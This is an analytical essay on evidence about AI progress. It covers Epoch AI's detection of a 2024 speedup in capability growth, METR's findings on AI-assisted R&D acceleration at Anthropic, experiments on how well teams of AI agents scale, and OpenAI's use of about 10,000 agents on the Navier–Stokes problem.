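| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 |

The longest horizons are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

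### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new best score, fitted two straight lines that meet at a point, and tried 5,000 dates for that point. The best fit was April 8, 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. The 90 percent confidence interval for the speedup is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speedup of 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

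Epoch AI connects the break with the rise of reasoning models, but the date is slightly too early for that. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and the confidence interval for the break ends in August. The method may explain the mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in late 2024, the fitted line has to start climbing beforehand. GPT-4 also distorts the earlier trend. It led the index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by less than a point. A long flat stretch followed by a catch-up makes the bend look sharper.

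OpenAI's best score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024. It then rose by 14 points in the seven months to o1, and by 10 points in the year after that. These figures are rough because the early scores have wide margins of error, but they suggest that OpenAI made a one-off jump and then progressed about twice as fast as before.

### Eight curves and four measures

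A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

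The researchers did this for the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. On the first three, a straight line predicted later models worse than curves that allowed for faster progress. The best candidate overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

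Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data aren't enough to determine whether the pace rose once and stayed there or has kept rising. The winning candidate also relies on some hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a trend line to reasoning models before any existed. The test shows that the new pace lasted long enough to be useful for forecasting.

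On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a real acceleration.

### The pace in 2026

Estimates of how long time horizons take to double have fallen steadily. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of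 harder tasks. These four doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold, 6.5-fold and 10-fold per year.

Most of that acceleration had happened by the start of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's first update for that year, already put the growth at about 10-fold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of labs' compute spending. A lab can easily increase a small budget tenfold, but it can't keep doing so for long once that budget is a large share of the total. By November, the growth of the horizons had not slowed, but it had not clearly sped up either. This comparison is approximate because the tasks changed.

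### Reinforcement learning and compute

Some unusually direct evidence about the cause of the 2024 break appeared in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, meaning their loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. If two models have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, something after the first stage probably made the difference. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures, which use Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

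| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's scores rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in the loss. At the pre-2024 pace of 8.3 points a year, that gain would have taken more than two and a half years, but the models came out 11 months apart. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

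This comparison is somewhat like an ablation, with the first stage of training held nearly constant. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions. Epoch AI notes that both changes arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Larger training runs are a less likely explanation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. That is less than a fivefold increase in about three years, although this compares different companies and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate.

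Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. Epoch AI and its collaborators used the index and estimates of training compute to calculate a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. If Anthropic's recent models needed less compute than outsiders thought, that figure may be too low for Anthropic, because better methods would account for more of the gains in capabilities.

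Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs need it both to test ideas and to train the models they release, so a lab could run many more experiments without making its final training runs much larger.

### Were more researchers the cause?

If λ, the growth equation's measure of parallelizability, is 0.5, then for extra researchers alone to have doubled the rate of progress, their number would have had to quadruple around the time of the break. It would also have had to grow faster afterwards to offset ideas getting harder to find.

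The growth in papers came too late to explain the faster rise in capabilities. Submissions to arXiv began to grow sharply only after September 2024, and AI writing accounts for part of that growth. The surge in papers on reasoning models began in January 2025, after DeepSeek had published its method. By then, OpenAI had already improved its models sharply with a method it kept secret. So the advance drew many researchers to reasoning models, much as AlexNet had drawn many to deep networks.

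The many researchers who worked on the method in 2025 may have helped sustain the faster pace, since large labs adopted a few of their improvements. But the re-tests suggest that most of the variants brought little improvement, and the labs had begun scaling up the method before outsiders could contribute much.

Paper counts are a poor guide to the researchers who matter most here, because the leading labs don't publish much of their work. Evidence about these labs' staff and experiment compute is patchy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a growth rate for one area, safety and alignment, where documented working time rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. Part of that increase came from existing researchers changing areas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their compute.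 That would help, but outsiders would need several years of such figures from each lab to tell whether experiments multiplied before capabilities began rising faster.

Crowding among companies better fits the timing of the faster rise. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, first place on the index has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder, and the typical leader has stayed there for about seven weeks. Rivalry may push labs to work faster. With several labs competing, the top score can also rise faster even if no single lab speeds up, because it follows whichever lab is improving fastest at the time.

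Company revenue shows how this can happen. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, became a bigger part of it.

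### Easy to check, easy to improve

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and labs have trained for them. If every lab crowds into the same few skills, those skills will improve faster even if overall progress doesn't speed up, and benchmarks that test them will exaggerate the change in overall progress.

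Work inside the labs is a useful check because it includes a lot that no benchmark covers. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged by type of work from 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

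On these figures, the length of task that agents complete half the time is about two to four hours, roughly a tenth of the longest horizon METR measured the next month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from this and similar data from Google that benchmark trends seriously overstate what models can do in practice. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. At a stricter 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

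The criticism applies more strongly to how capable models are than to whether they are improving. A success rate that doubles in seven months on messy, real tasks is still fast progress. But the series begins in March 2026, so it can't show whether progress on such tasks was slower before reasoning models. WeirdML also has little early data. The acceleration is well established for the skills that labs targeted, but there is hardly any evidence about other skills.

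### A second speedup at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR staff access to internal data and researchers for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

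The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which includes several unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. The figure is 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic had previously progressed unusually slowly, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

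*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, in simulations, its method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months. Real data have been much harder to interpret. The simulations assumed a single change of slope, whereas Anthropic's scores may combine a change of slope with a jump. Its Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for this gain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that a similar split, with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits well.

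Both readings leave some acceleration, but Ord's cuts the increase over the old rate by more than half, and dprkay's cuts it by 30 percent. Defenders of METR's figure reply that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge that reply.

Another objection, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have had the 2024 speedup late. nostalgebraist looked at each lab separately and found that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each lab sped up once, so the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, could have affected them at different times.

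Epoch AI's public scores support the first half of this. Anthropic's best score rose about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, with no obvious lasting change around 2024. The explanation is less convincing, because Kaplan's figures show that Claude Sonnet had gained 10 points by February 2025 with almost no change in pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore already gaining a good deal from later stages of training well before its pace changed, though perhaps still on a small scale.

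### AI help and the labs' own accounts

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Its rough guess is that AI help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's summary of the reasoning, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but would not explain why it has lasted.

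That argument is stronger against a burst of hiring than against a breakthrough. A new training method kept progress fast for more than a year after 2024, while AI agents could do little research. A breakthrough could have had the same effect at Anthropic.

Reports from Anthropic's staff are more direct evidence. One researcher told METR that promising directions had been found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost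 none earlier in the year.

OpenAI's researchers valued their coding agents much less. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60 percent with agents can do as much work as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The two surveys cover different companies and models, and neither measures actual output. People are also poor judges of how fast they would have worked with other tools. The sevenfold difference between the answers is still a good reason not to base a precise estimate on either survey.

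Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached that threshold. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic then said in filings for its stock-market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold and later, by Rodriguez's account, that it had. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

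### What the speedup implies about research effort

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capability growth at Anthropic, it must have raised research effort by much more than double. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour.

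Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a lab that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that tripling the rate takes about ten times as much labour. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate depends on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If labour matters twice as much, tripling the rate takes only about five times as much labour.

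Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, uses the same result in *Updates from METR report* to test how far research can speed up without faster growth in compute. On the strictest view of bottlenecks, extra labour would have achieved almost nothing, because researchers would have been waiting for experiments. Davidson thinks a twofold speedup rules that view out. A compute shortage could still slow research later, as in Trammell's model, where extra effort helps only up to a ceiling. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

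Davidson adds that if AI help did not cause the speedup, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as the success of reinforcement learning. In the growth equation, that would be a change in c or β, which would speed up progress without extra effort.

All this makes it very hard to estimate λ from the frontier. When progress is steady, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each year research effort doubles and efficiency rises sixfold. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.39 fits this perfectly, and so does a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.10. Doubling the number of researchers would immediately double the pace of progress in the first case but raise it by only 19 percent in the second. Erdil and colleagues' estimates from historical data on software were similarly weak.

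The ratio of λ to β is the important number for forecasting what happens when AI does all the research. If effort grows in proportion to A, the level of the software, the rate of progress is proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time whenever λ is larger than β. The effect of crowding depends on λ itself, and measuring λ requires a sudden change in effort of known size.

Anthropic's speedup is a poor basis for estimating λ, because Cotra's labour gain describes people who get ten days of work done in one and don't have to divide a problem among themselves or wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, however many. If the gain is treated as extra researchers anyway, and algorithms improved three times as fast because effort rose 12-fold, λ would be about 0.44. It would be about 0.8 if staff exaggerate and effort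 rose only fourfold.

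## Teams of AI agents working on one problem

With AI agents, a lab can change research effort suddenly and by a known amount. It can give one agent six hours to work on a problem, then give a hundred copies of that agent the same problem and time limit. The copies are equally skilled, and none remembers the earlier attempt. A lab can't do this with people. For example, nobody could rerun the 2013 ImageNet contest with six teams instead of 24, because the entrants would already know what works. Trammell expects extra effort to stop helping at some ceiling, and suggested using agents to look for it.

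An experiment comparing a team of agents with a single agent has to hold either time or spending fixed. If time is fixed, a hundred agents cost about a hundred times as much as one, and any improvement means the extra agents were useful. If spending is fixed, each of the hundred agents gets a hundredth of the money, so to match the single agent, the team has to get as much done as one agent working a hundred times as long as each member.

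In the growth equation, the effective effort of R agents working for a time T is T × R^λ, where λ is parallelizability. If R agents share one agent's budget, T is divided by R, so effective effort is proportional to R^(λ − 1). With a λ of 0.5, four agents on one agent's budget put in half as much effective effort as a single agent, so a team that matches the single agent at equal spending has done better than the equation predicts.

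### Up to 1,024 agents on one program

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used by far the largest teams and fixed the length of every run at six hours. All runs used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. The agents worked on the five hardest tasks from ProgramBench, in which they write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, without internet access. The existing programs included pandoc, a document converter, and FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes.

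In most teams of AI agents, a lead agent assigns the work, so the team can grow only as large as that agent can manage. Agensh has no leader, and every worker gets the same instructions apart from its identity number. Each worker reads what the others have done, claims a piece of work, does it, tests it and merges it into the shared code. Workers also post to a shared log that includes failed approaches, which the NanoGPT speedrun mostly doesn't record.

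| Task | Agents | Tests passed | Points gained per doubling of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five programs | 1 | 19.31% | – |
| | 8 | 20.68% | 0.5 |
| | 32 | 26.52% | 2.9 |
| | 128 | 28.78% | 1.1 |
| pandoc | 1 | 33.89% | – |
| | 128 | 50.94% | 2.4 |
| | 1,024 | 55.06% | 1.4 |

More agents helped at every step, but on pandoc the gain per doubling fell by more than 40 percent after 128 agents. Each extra point took about 45 extra hours of agents' work up to 128 agents, and about 1,300 between 128 and 1,024. Zhan and colleagues give no margin of error, so the uneven gains across the five programs may be partly luck.

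Crowding may not explain all of the decline on pandoc. Agents probably pass the easy tests first, so further points are harder to gain for a team of any size. Comparing how long different teams take to reach the same score avoids this problem. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests at the half-hour check, 32 agents at the one-hour check and 8 agents after an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.4. Because the checks were half an hour apart, the true speedup could have been as low as twofold, for a λ of 0.25, or well above threefold.

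The shared log spares the agents most of the need to talk to each other. Brooks's law would suggest that 1,024 agents would otherwise spend all their time talking, because there are more than 500,000 possible pairs. The workers also developed some habits that nobody had programmed. In the largest pandoc run, several workers specialised in merging other workers' code. A worker with finished code would contact a few of these specialists, hand the code to the first that replied and cancel the other requests. On another program, a team of 32 withdrew its approval of a change after one worker found a case where the change failed. These are anecdotes from long logs, and it isn't clear how much such habits raised the scores.

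The experiment concerns reproducing software rather than doing research. The program already exists, tests show when a piece is right, and the work is fairly easy to divide, since different workers can, for example, write the code for different document formats. Researchers often spend much of their effort finding out what the pieces are, so a λ of 0.4 for pandoc may be too high for research that depends on a chain of discoveries.

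### Four agents on one agent's budget

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead held spending fixed and compared one agent, four agents that worked separately, and a team of four that could see one another's programs and periodically started over. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each setup ran three times per task. The table gives the average of the best scores.

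| Task | Better if | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points | higher | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Algorithm problem, score | higher | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Program for a simulated chip, cycles | lower | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a small language model, loss | lower | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Only the last task is AI research in the usual sense. As in the speedrun, the agents edit a program that trains a language model, but here training lasts five minutes and the aim is the lowest loss. The other three are optimisation problems, in which the agents look for better solutions to a precisely defined puzzle. Four separate agents beat one on all three puzzles but did no better than one on model training.

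Luck can explain most of this pattern. The single agent's results varied a lot on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 210,000 points in the programming contest. The best of four attempts is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical attempt. Applying this rule to the single agent's results gives 1,011 for the contest, 70.4 for the algorithm problem and 1,223 for the chip. The four agents' results match the last two predictions almost exactly, and the contest prediction is about 5 percent too high. On model training, the single agent's runs barely differed, so picking the best of four would have gained almost nothing.

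The calculation is rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread and each of the four agents had only a quarter of the money. But the single agents tended to stall early, so the smaller budgets probably made little difference to the four agents' results. A lucky search on one of these puzzles is also a real gain, unlike a lucky score on a short exam, because it produces a better program.

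Extra agents may still be useful for model training despite the tie. Four agents working at the same time can use up a given budget in about a quarter of the time, so they may have reached the same loss much sooner. The tie also doesn't show that λ is 1, because all the agents had largely stopped improving.

The agents stalled because their growing record of past attempts led them to make smaller changes and reason less about each one. In the contest, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before its history was first deleted. On the chip task, 532 of the single agent's 763 turns produced no new program. Tan and colleagues therefore deleted the team's whole history three times in each run, keeping only the best program so far. After 32 of the 36 deletions, the team found a better program in the next round.

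They also tried this on agents that had already stalled in the contest. A single agent that started afresh gained 4.5 percent for $3.44, while four separate agents that kept their old records gained 1.9 percent for $27.51. The four started from a higher score, which was harder to improve, but the comparison still suggests that some problems that seem to need more researchers need fresh ones instead. The team of four that started afresh had the largest average gain, 9.2 percent, but the results varied too much for three runs to show how much of it came from having four agents.

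### Shared findings and specialised roles

Whether agents should share what they find is less obvious than the simple models of parallel search suggest. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents trying to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. In one arrangement the agents worked independently, in another they shared their findings, and in a third they also had different roles. Agents with different roles still worked on the whole kernel, but each had its own instructions about what to look for, its own notes and its own procedures.

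Testing four kernels with each of two models gave eight comparisons. In one, every arrangement failed. Sharing alone produced a faster kernel than independent work in five of the other seven. In the remaining two, both with the weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, sharing alone produced a slower kernel, by 31 percent in the worse case. Sharing combined with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven, and these kernels took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from independent work.

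If the three arrangements were equally good, one of them would win all seven comparisons by luck only about once in 730 experiments. But Zhou and colleagues ran each comparison only once, did not match the amount of computing across arrangements, and tested a system they had designed. The result is good evidence that how a team is organised affects its results, but much weaker evidence about which part of the organisation made the difference.

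They suggest that sharing can do harm because the whole team may start chasing the same doubtful diagnosis when one agent announces a problem it can't explain. Their system therefore lets the leader bring in only one other agent to help with an unsolved problem, while solutions can go to everyone who might need them. Agents are supposed to test a solution on their own code before adopting it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their full system with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on four AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model harder to misuse. Codex and each agent in the team had two hours. The team did better on all four tasks with both models, although the margin on one task was tiny. The team had more agents and was also organised differently, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those two differences.

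The choice of model often mattered more than the use of a team. Codex with the stronger model, GPT-6-Astra, beat the team with GPT-5.6-Luna on four of six measures. The six were these four tasks, kernel speed and a test of computer work. Codex with GPT-6-Astra sped up kernels 6.3-fold on average, compared with 2.3-fold for the team with GPT-5.6-Luna. This supports Tadepalli's objection to counting all researchers as equivalent, at least over a few hours' work.

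### Keeping the ideas different

A hundred copies of one model may have the same idea a hundred times, like Trammell's hundred Einsteins. Diversity seems to matter. A 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues at Meta, cited in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), found that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts how well it does on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering.

Larger teams of agents can produce more varied ideas if they are designed to do so. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that research proposals became more diverse when teams had more agents, longer discussions or more varied personas. More varied critics also made the final proposals more feasible. However, only another language model, GPT-4, judged the proposals' quality, and nobody carried out the research.

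The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes limits to what teams of AI agents gain from more members, discussion and diversity. Proposals from VirSci, a system that simulates a scientific community, scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent. VirSci worked best with eight members, five rounds of discussion and half the maximum diversity. Another study found that three rounds of criticism and revision are often enough.

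Sharing also reduces variety, since agents' proposals become more alike as soon as they read one another's full solutions, as Tan and colleagues note. Sharing spreads good ideas too, but that benefit grows over a long run, so a team with a short deadline may do better if its members work alone. Assigning roles, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, is one way to spread good ideas while keeping some variety, because agents with different instructions can use the same finding differently.

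### More agents or more thinking

A team also produces more text than one agent, and language models generally do better when they can write more before answering. Part of a team's advantage may therefore come from the extra text rather than the number of workers. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured this with a model they trained to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0 percent and a single agent scored 23.8 percent.

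A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's average gain across the benchmarks. Eight independent agents, with a selector to pick the best answer, did about as well as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time and just over half the independent agents' time. If all nine members were working, a threefold speedup gives a λ of 0.5, close to the estimate for pandoc.

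Models also have to learn teamwork. On 12 of 16 benchmarks, two other models each scored lower in the same organisation than they did alone. Even the trained organisation started slowly on long tasks, because its agents spent time hiring and planning, and it did not improve results on coding benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues found the largest gains in knowledge work that agents could divide among themselves. Agensh did help with programming, but its programs were very large, with up to 2.8 million lines of code in the originals, which left far more work to divide.

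Searching the web is also easy to divide. R&D World (2026) compiled figures from Anthropic's system cards on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Working in a team raised Claude Mythos 5's score from 88.0 to 93.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.3 to 88.5 percent. This helps with finding information that already exists, which is only one part of research.

### An unusual route to a famous problem

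In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on a problem that was clearly research. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Some versions of the problem allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

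Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the use of computers on such questions to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid spinning in a cylinder. They used the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes for fluids without friction. After the simulation suggested a singularity, they proved that one existed by accounting for every possible error in the calculation. Similar techniques soon dominated the field.

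Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a different approach in a 2021 doctoral thesis, one that did not need a computer. With his adviser, Diego Córdoba, he combined infinitely many smooth solutions into a cascade that produces a singularity. By 2023 they had proved that this happens in a version of the Euler equations with an outside force. The force for each solution was smooth, but the combined force could be irregular. The remaining step was to find a cascade whose combined force was smooth.

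Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, then took up the problem with help from several AI models. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was using this approach, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. They made slow progress for most of a year. By August 22, 2026, they had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

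### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had just begun training a much stronger model and decided to try it on all the problems still open, along with some easier ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that the smoothness can break down.

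The first important result came on one of the easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, working together for about 50 hours, showed that a singularity can form under the Euler equations with no outside force. This surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups.

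The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

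OpenAI acted like the laboratory director in Kitcher's fable, who can move people to a neglected method all at once. It started with groups of agents pursuing opposite answers to the same question, and no agent risked a career by working on the less likely one. OpenAI also moved agents only after work on a smaller problem had shown which direction was promising.

The number of agents may still have mattered little. OpenAI reports no smaller run from the same starting point to compare with the 10,000-agent run. After the 50 hours on Euler, at most about 38 of the 88 hours remained. To do what 10,000 agents did in 38 hours, a team of 100 would have needed about five months if λ were 1, ten days if it were 0.4, as in the pandoc runs, and the same 38 hours if it were zero. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and a better model can matter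 more than a larger team. This was a single uncontrolled run in which the number of agents, the model and the starting material all changed.

### Credit and the cost of the race

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models for some of their work. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone, though Quanta Magazine thought his statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from their data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

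The race caused some of the problems that Hill and Stein found in structural biology. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned a more elegant account of their results, but rushed to publish after word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". The larger problem may come later. Understanding AI argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. They could then no longer build on one another's partial results.

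### The new idea and the crowd's part

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade is the strongest candidate for the fundamental advance. It was new, it worked on several related systems of equations, and both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. The pair developed the method while most of their colleagues were using a different one. Their work would have been available to OpenAI's agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet.

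The crowd supplied the last step, from a promising method to a singularity with both friction and a smooth force. That was a major achievement on a question open for about 90 years, but it isn't clear that it required a crowd. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already found a smooth force for the Euler equations with help only from AI models. They also say they have a proof, not yet verified, for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. This suggests a small team might have reached the full result too, though perhaps months later.

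The agents may also have contributed a fundamental idea of their own. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 result for the Euler equations needed an outside force, but the agents' result did not. If mathematicians can apply the agents' construction to other equations, it will count as more than the completion of someone else's plan. Even then, the idea would have come from the nearly 100 agents that worked on Euler, before OpenAI moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes.
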